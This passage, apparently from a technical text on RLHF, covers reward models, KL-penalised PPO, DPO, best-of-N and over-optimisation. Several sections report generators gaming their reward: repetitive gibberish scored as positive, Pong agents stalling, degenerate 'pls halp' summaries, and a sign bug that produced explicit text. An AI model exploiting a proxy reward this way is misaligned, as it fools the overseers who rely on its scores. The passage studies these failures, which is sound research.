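The comparisons usually come from many people, but the reward model gives each response a single score for all of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the direct answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference from a group in which every person is unsure and picks the direct answer 60% of the time. Only the first group contains a large minority who will be consistently dissatisfied with direct answers.

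A pooled reward model produces a large difference in scores when choices are unanimous and none when they are evenly split, so Gârbacea goes too far in saying that it can't distinguish the two. However, a small difference can come from doubt within each person or from conflict between people, and the scores don't show which.

With more than two responses, pooling can also depart from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank a direct answer first, an answer with caveats second and a referral to an expert last. The other 40% rank the answer with caveats first, the referral second and the direct answer last. If each person always chooses according to their ranking, and people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for the answer with caveats, 1.24 for the direct answer and 0 for the referral, so the answer with caveats scores highest even though most people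 prefer the direct answer.

| Pair | People who choose the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer or caveats | 60% | 42% |
| Direct answer or referral | 60% | 78% |
| Caveats or referral | 100% | 82% |

The answer with caveats gets the highest score, although 60% of people would rather have the direct one. The Borda count also ranks this answer first. In this old voting method, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With 100 voters, the direct answer gets 120 points, the one with caveats 140 and the referral 40.

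The agreement is no accident. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. When people compare all pairs equally often, this means that for every response i

sum over j of (actual share choosing i over j) = sum over j of (predicted share choosing i over j)

The right-hand side increases with a response's score, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate, as the Borda count does. Real reward models only approximate this ranking, because the network cannot set every score independently and no dataset contains all pairs equally often.

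Whether the outcome is fair is a matter of judgement. The Borda winner is a compromise that nobody ranks last. But the direct answer would have won if the referral had not been in the comparisons, so the result between the other two options depends on including one that hardly anyone wants. Arrow's theorem in economics shows that no method of combining rankings can avoid this kind of dependence while also meeting a few other reasonable conditions. Gârbacea cites the theorem only as motivation, since it concerns rankings and reward models work with probabilities. The conclusion that every way of pooling preferences involves a choice of values still applies to reward models.

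Gârbacea proposes learning separate preferences for each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Personalised models have done 15 to 30% better than general ones on the LaMP benchmark. The approach suits differences of taste, such as how much detail an explanation should have. It is less suitable for accuracy, because a person who prefers a false summary should not get one. Gârbacea also acknowledges that it could trap users in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate.

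### Reward models that write a critique

The reward models described so far turn a text into a number without giving reasons. Many reward models of 2025 and 2026 are instead language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. This lets the model work through a problem before judging a response, and a person can read the critique. Some of these models compare two responses at a time, which takes a lot of compute during reinforcement learning, since ranking eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. Others score each response separately and need only eight.

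In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) use only ordinary comparisons to train a model that scores each response separately. For each pair, the model writes four critiques with scores for the chosen response and four for the rejected one. A critique of the chosen response gets a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a critique of the rejected response gets one if its score is below the chosen response's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded critiques more likely. They also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability itself as the reward, but the model kept widening the gap between scores that were already in the right order, and training collapsed.

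The baseline for this method was a plain Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same language model, Qwen3-32B, on the same 21,000 comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small errors but not to style. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
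| Plain score (Bradley–Terry) | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Critique, then a score for each response | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Critique, then a choice between two responses | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The gain of 5.5 points is fairly strong evidence, because the data and the starting model were the same. The critique may account for only part of the gain. Removing it from a version with 8 billion parameters lowered the average score by 2.4 points, to 71.6, which still equals the average of the plain scorer four times its size.

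Writing critiques takes time, so the plain scorer was still the fastest in actual training. The critique model's scores also tied in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons, and a tie gives the text generator nothing to learn from. Averaging eight critiques per response cut ties to 0.47% and raised the average score over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4, but it required generating eight times as many critiques.

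A correct verdict can also follow from a poor critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe a model that compared two explanations of the French Revolution. It picked the better one for its structure and called both factually correct, but the human critic had rejected the other for historical errors. They compared models' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of the correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those by a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the same models rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so a reward based only on whether the verdict is correct also rewards lucky guesses.

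Song and colleagues report better results, with AI judges rating 95.9% of their model's critiques as factually correct. But that figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues tested such judging on 49 critiques they had checked themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of them when it judged the critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. The comparison method is also biased, since it can mark down a valid objection that the human critic did not mention.

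Wang and colleagues address the problem by using human critiques in training. A correct verdict earns an extra reward if the critique makes the same main points as a person's. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second network learns to estimate the extra reward for examples without them. In a controlled test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra reward improved results on all seven benchmarks. The table compares their larger model with others on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, and on the average score across all seven benchmarks.

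| Model | Output | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | Score only | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Score only | 80.7% | 71.8% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | Critique and verdict | 46.8% | 57.6% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Critique and verdict | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 32 billion | Critique and verdict | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5, without special training | Critique and verdict | 83.4% | 74.6% |

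Plain scorers are clearly better among the small models, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer still slightly beats the 32-billion-parameter critique model on RewardBench 2. Critique models improve much more with size and lead on the overall average. The models in this table differ in training data as well as method, so the table is better evidence for choosing between existing models than for a general claim about critiques.

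Benchmark accuracy is only an indirect measure of how useful a reward model is for training, so Wang and colleagues trained two text generators, one against their 7-billion-parameter critique model and one against a version rewarded only for correct verdicts. Four AI judges preferred the first generator's answers 52.3% of the time and the second's 39.4%, with the rest tied. The first generator's answers were also shorter.

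## Training the text generator against the reward model

A reward model can only score existing text, so Ziegler and colleagues used its scores to train the text generator to write better text.

### Each token as an action

Although a reward model scores a whole response, the generator chooses one token at a time, and PPO treats each token, rather than the whole response, as an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, and chance plays no part in this step.

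The reward model scores each text only once, at the end, so a summary may get a single score for 75 token choices. The algorithm has to estimate from many samples which tokens raised the score and which lowered it.

### The penalised reward

The generator's reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here r is the score for response y to prompt x, π is the text generator's probability for that response, ρ is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the generator's own responses is the KL divergence.

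The logarithm is a sum over the response's tokens, so a program can deduct each token's share in turn. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the 2019 style experiments by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The table uses this example and adds a reward model score of 0.4 and a β of 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks.

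| Token | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, generator | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.869 | −3.234 | 0.635 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |

The rewards add up to 0.361, slightly less than the score. The first two tokens get a small bonus because the generator now gives them a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalty can be negative in a single sample, but its average over many samples cannot. Hugging Face's version of the example leaves out the minus sign, so it adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

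Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied and keeps the generator close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only how happy or vivid the text was.

Without the penalty, a generator trained with the Amazon review classifier as its reward answered different prompts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for such output corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive. Adding a bonus for variety did not help, and the new output had phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The penalty splits into −β ln π, which rewards variety, and +β ln ρ, which rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability.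 A variety bonus supplies only the first term, and there are far more ways to write varied nonsense than varied English.

### Holding the drift at a target

Runs with the same β but different random starts sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β after each batch:

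e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the divergence is 8, the relative error of 0.33 is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after 35 batches. The targets were 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 for the description task. For summaries, the group kept β fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

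### The best policy for a given penalty

The penalised reward has an exact optimum. For one prompt, the average reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses. Now define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression for r(y) into the formula for J leaves

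J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL from reference |
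|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

A weaker penalty moves more probability to the best-scoring response and increases the divergence. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too small or too large for another whose scores have a different spread. Adding 10 to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because Z and each response's unnormalized probability grow by the same factor. The optimum therefore does not depend on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined.

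Nobody can compute Z for real text, because that would require scoring every possible response. The generator therefore has to approach the optimum gradually, by training on samples.

### One batch of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. The 2019 style tasks used 2 million episodes, split into about 1,950 batches of 1,024.

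1. The program draws 1,024 prompts, has the generator write a continuation for each, and records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each continuation, and the program subtracts the penalty token by token. Any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 gets a fixed score of −1, because labellers only saw continuations that ended at one.
3. The program estimates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went than expected after that choice.
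4. It changes the generator's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. It does this four times with the same batch.
5. It discards the batch and samples a new one from the changed generator.

The expectations in step 3 come from a value function, a learned predictor of the reward still to come. Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and ignore the penalty. The value function predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.6 after it and 0.5 after the second. The changes are 0.4, −0.1 and, when the actual reward arrives, 0.5. A token's advantage is its own change plus the later ones, which shrink by a factor λ for each token in between. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the advantages are

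- third token: 0.5
- second token: −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.375
- first token: 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.375 = 0.756

The second token lowered the prediction, but its advantage is positive because the response still ended better than expected. A smaller λ would give more weight to the value function's immediate predictions and less to the final outcome. This would reduce noise but make the advantages depend more on the accuracy of those predictions. Hugging Face found that the 2019 code then rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

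Step 4 carries the main risk. Generating text is slow, so it pays to use each batch several times, but repeated updates on the same samples can change the generator far too much. PPO limits this by clipping. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the recorded one to get a ratio, and maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective from 0.5 to 0.6, but going on to 0.15 leaves it at 0.6, so the update has no reason to go further. With an advantage of −0.5, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. If the probability of that bad token has instead risen to 0.15, the minimum picks the unclipped value of −0.75, so the training still corrects the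 mistake in full.

Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. A KL penalty on each update, measured from the previous policy, averaged at most 0.74. The penalty in the text experiments instead measures total drift from the frozen reference model. A text generator needs both limits, because many small, clipped updates can still add up to a model that produces gibberish. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a hard limit on each update without heavy extra computation.

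### Details that change the result

PPO has many small settings that papers tend to mention briefly or leave out. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, documents more than 20 such settings, some of them essential.

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the token that marks the end of a text, because its training used only that output. In one example, the outputs during the text were mostly between about −4 and −7, while the output at the end was 0.65. A summary without an end token has no valid score, so the program gives it −1, which also discourages rambling. The generator may not learn to produce the end token if the program also uses it to pad short texts, because training then ignores it.

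They also turned off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same network gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO's ratios would differ from 1 before any update and the KL penalty would be unreliable. The value function started as a copy of the reward model, which improves the first updates because the reward model already predicts scores for finished text.

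The choice of programming library can affect training. Hugging Face found that PyTorch and TensorFlow use a small constant differently in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Early in training, with the same nominal settings, the largest probability ratio was 1.81 in PyTorch and 1.23 in the original TensorFlow code, and clipping occurred 4.4 times as often in PyTorch. In one PyTorch run with a larger version of GPT-2, the divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

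Runs can differ by chance even when everything else is fixed. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues drifted to about 50 and 85 nats and produced words without spaces between them. Both achieved a higher penalised reward than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rarely preferred their summaries to human-written ones. A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence that a run has gone well.

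### A test with a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues used the Amazon review classifier as a synthetic judge to study the optimisation separately from human error. The true reward was the log odds that a text was positive, and the judge always picked the highest-scoring of four continuations. The researchers trained a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 five times at each setting, with a target of 8 nats. Training with a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of the judge's answers worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score, and sometimes progressed faster early on. Christiano and colleagues had also seen faster progress with learned rewards on some robotics tasks.

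With a known reward, the researchers could also estimate the optimum. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β), as in the formula for π\*. After 2 million episodes, the length of their main runs, PPO's reward was well below the optimum for the same divergence. Much longer training closed most of the gap, so the main experiments probably stopped when more training could still have raised the generator's score from its reward model.

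The estimate was impractical at larger divergences because sampling from the reference model would almost never produce the continuations that the optimal policy favours. At a divergence of 8 nats, those continuations are typically about 3,000 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference model, and at 15 nats they are over 3 million times as likely.

### Happier and more vivid stories

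For the style tasks with real labellers, Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter model on different numbers of human comparisons. To compare two models, they showed three labellers two continuations from each model for each of 1,024 book excerpts. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the majority preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons.

| Compared with | Sentiment | Description |
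|---|---|---|
| The model before reward learning | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |

Using four times as many comparisons brought almost no improvement, and gathering them during training instead of beforehand made no clear difference. Performance fell only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons. Each comparison included four continuations, so 5,000 comparisons cover 20,000 short texts, about 1% of what the generator wrote during training.

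Training changed how the model continued an excerpt in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In one continuation by the original model, the leader of the three asks to speak to the police officer. In one by the trained model, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them". The model trained on the classifier sometimes sounded like a customer review. In a scene where a character named Ailia rises to face a man called Gunnar, one of its continuations begins "I love this. I love this whole room." This would suit a hotel review but makes little sense in the story, a problem labellers could detect but the classifier could not.

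The instructions told labellers to choose the happier or more vivid text, so even an 88% win rate does not mean that the stories were better. The researchers gave no margins of error because they could not estimate how much results would vary between training runs. One model trained on 2,500 comparisons did poorly at description, which they attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning.

### A reversed sign

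During the project, a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If R becomes −R, the generator earns more for low scores and also for text that the reference model finds unlikely, and the usual result is incoherent. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, leaving

−r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

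The optimal policy for this reward is proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β), so it favors natural text with the lowest scores. Because labellers had to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested adapting the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that had gone wrong. The accident also shows that the KL penalty offers little protection by itself, since it worked as intended throughout and made the worst output fluent.

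### Picking the best of many samples

PPO is complicated and needs up to four networks in memory: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Best-of-N sampling avoids reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the program samples N responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

With the three responses from the earlier example and N = 4, the program returns A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. It returns B with the remaining probability of 0.42. The average score is 1.10 at a divergence of 0.47 nats, while the optimal policy with the same divergence would average 1.15.

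The divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 nats for N = 64. Matching the 10 nats of the sentiment task would take about 60,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-N suits small changes much better than large ones.

Best-of-N is a useful baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of the optimiser, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If best-of-N gives good text and PPO does not, the fault probably lies with PPO. In their dialogue experiment, the benefit of extra samples levelled off at about 128. The drawback of best-of-N is that it requires heavy computation for every user's question, whereas PPO requires it once, during training.

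### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model as well. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the rearranged formula for the optimal policy:

r(y) = β ln(π\*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from its probabilities, except for the unknown Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

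P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = β ln(π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected))

This matches the numbers in the table. At β = 0.5, the probability of response C rises from 0.10 to 0.715, and that of B falls from 0.20 to 0.193. The two terms are 0.98 and −0.02, so D is 1, which equals the difference between the scores of C and B.

The loss is −ln P, as for an ordinary reward model, but training adjusts the text generator. At the start, the generator equals the reference model, so D is 0 and P is 0.5 for every pair. Each step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the generator currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the generator can degenerate. Training needs only the stored comparisons and two networks, and the generator does not have to generate text during training. *A Survey of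 Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods over 22 runs on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the known reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. On Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

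Later evidence is less favourable to DPO. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, and the scores implied by DPO predicted human choices less accurately at all three model sizes. They suggest one reason may be that a reward model can change a score easily through its last layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. So although the two losses are equivalent in theory, a real network may fit one better than the other. DPO in its basic form also learns only from responses that someone has already judged, while PPO can train on new responses to any prompt.

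### Optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, list PPO, DPO, best-of-N and GRPO as widely used methods. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a variant of PPO without a value function. The generator writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score is used as the expected score. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the differences are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Dividing by their standard deviation of 1.87 gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Omitting the value function saves the memory a fourth network would need, but GRPO does not try to distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response.

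The group at Apple also proved that the optimal policy, the best any method could achieve, raises the average score by β times the sum of the two KL divergences between it and the reference model, one in each direction. In the three-response example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.34 and 0.28, and their sum of 0.62 matches the gain from 0.40 to 1.02. Using the formula directly requires samples from the optimal policy, which nobody has, but the researchers rewrote it so that about 1,000 samples per prompt from the reference model are usually enough to estimate the gain.

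They then compared real methods with this limit, using a 1-billion-parameter model for Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every divergence tested, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported the best run of each. This is less encouraging than the 2019 result, where longer training closed most of the gap on a simpler reward.

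Best-of-N is an impractical replacement because it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences. The limit applies only to the reward model's score, so getting closer to it improves the text only if the score still reflects what people want. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the trained methods may fall short because they see fewer responses per prompt or because the rewards are poorly calibrated, but they leave the cause to future work.

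## What happens as the generator moves away from the judged samples

Christiano and colleagues trained some Pong agents using only comparisons gathered at the start of training. The labels came from a synthetic judge, so they contained no mistakes. Even so, training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, and its volleys could repeat the same sequence endlessly. The early clips came from an agent that could not yet play, so they probably showed many points lost and few won. The reward model learned only part of the true reward from them, and the agent maximised that part.

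Text generators have the same problem. The reward model learns from the reference model's texts but then has to score texts from a generator that changes with every update. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how it usually develops in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, a high predicted reward corresponds to real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the generator towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

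A reward model may have been trained on very few examples of such text. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's continuations contains an odd phrase. The 5,000 comparisons in a style task cover 20,000 continuations, so labellers see the phrase about twice. A generator that used the phrase in every continuation, but otherwise wrote like the reference model, would have a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. That is within the 10-nat target of the sentiment task, yet the reward model's score for the phrase would be based on about two examples.

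### Offline, online and batched collection

The obvious remedy is to ask people about the generator's new texts while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues compared this online collection with offline collection, where all the labels come from samples of the original model. In the online runs, labellers judged samples from the current generator, and the group regularly refitted the reward model to all the labels so far. If N₀ is the number of labels before training and N the final total, the number required before episode n was

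N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Labellers had to supply 44% of the additional labels by a quarter of the way through training and 75% by halfway, and training paused if they fell behind. This schedule gives the reward model a good start but keeps some labels for text that the generator learns to write later. Christiano and colleagues also slowed their labelling over time for the same reason.

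The table shows how often labellers preferred the online model's text. Each figure comes from 1,024 prompts and a majority of three labellers.

| Task | Comparisons for each model | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Physical description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit summaries, without explaining the difference. The two methods tied on the style tasks. The researchers suggest this may be because these tasks need very little data, since pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few labelled examples.

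Online collection's advantage for summaries is less certain than the percentages suggest. Results varied considerably between runs, and repeating runs with human labels was expensive. On news, the online model's average ROUGE score was three points higher, but the researchers warn that this gap may be largely noise. The win rates come from the same runs, so they may be noisy too. In another Reddit comparison, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by chance or poor labels. Still, online collection did better on both datasets, and the researchers found that the offline model's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate, so online collection probably has some real benefit.

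Online collection was also hard to run. Labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran at once, and a bug in any of them broke the whole process. The researchers could rarely improve one part on its own, and often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Checking labels quickly enough was also difficult. This affected the offline experiments too, because the researchers had expected online collection to be crucial and demanded the same fast turnaround for all labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well offline training would do with slower, more careful labelling.

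Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches was the best compromise. The experimenters collect labels on the original model's samples, fit a reward model, and freeze it while they train the generator. They then collect labels on the new generator's samples and repeat. Labellers can take as long as they need, and each part of the system can run separately. Jiwei Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for a restricted dialogue task, after finding in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

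Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach, though they call it "offline". As their generator moved, they collected comparisons that included its newer summaries. They trained an earlier version of the reward model on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of these included a summary by a generator trained with PPO, and that generator was just 1.8 nats from its supervised starting point. They trained the final version on about 65,000 comparisons, of which some 14,700 included a summary by PPO-trained generators up to 19 nats away. The final generators ended 14 and 18 nats away, so their reward models had already been trained on text at a similar distance. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample, and they think a simpler procedure would probably work as well.

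### Approval rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of generators against the earlier reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each generator's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Training past the point where approval starts to fall is called over-optimisation.

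One of these generators had drifted 250 nats. The reward model's training data included no optimised summaries from generators that had drifted more than about 3 nats, so it had very little basis for judging this one's summaries. For a post about a broken fridge, the generator wrote a summary that begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It wrote almost the same sentence for other posts, with a different subject. Most of the summaries end with a plea such as "pls halp", which may be an extreme form of the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model's bias towards requests for advice. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

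Programmed scores such as ROUGE have the same weakness. The group used best-of-N sampling with up to 2,048 samples to optimise either ROUGE or one of several reward models. Approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

The group also measured how well each score predicted labellers' choices between two summaries by the same model. The table compares a supervised model with the final generator, both with 6.7 billion parameters.

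| Who or what agrees with a labeller | Summaries by the supervised model | Summaries by the final generator |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE's accuracy fell to chance. The reward model was also less accurate on the final generator's summaries, but so were the labellers, because the summaries had become harder to tell apart, so there is no clear sign that the reward model had lost accuracy relative to labellers at a drift of 14 nats. The labellers' accuracy figure has a standard error of six points, however, and a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

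### A large reward model in place of people

Charting the rise and fall precisely would take a great many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always choosing the response it scored higher. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised generators against a smaller model and used the gold model to measure the true result.

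*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization (2023)* explains why the gold model should be much larger than the others. Human preferences are probably too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and the size difference simulates this limitation.

Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They used best-of-N sampling with a reward model of only 12 million parameters.

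| Samples | Answer with the highest score | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model picked the right answer from 10 samples, but from 100 it picked one that it scored much higher and the gold model scored lower. The last row also shows a limit of the method, since the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers averaged over many.

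Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to 0. The average gold score then follows one of two curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The first term is the initial gain and the second is the growing loss from over-optimisation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and where ln d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning.

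The next table uses invented constants to show the shapes of the curves, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 0.89 |
| 150 | 12.2 | out of reach | 0.73 |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0.00 |

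Best-of-N peaks at 4 nats of divergence, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, while reinforcement learning peaks at 55. This fits the general pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning needs far more divergence both to improve the text and to spoil it. The same number of nats therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. The methods look much more alike when optimisation is measured by the small model's score instead of nats, and Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same with human judges.

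The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Part of the loss comes from plain noise. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed around 0. Among responses with a given predicted score, the average true score is

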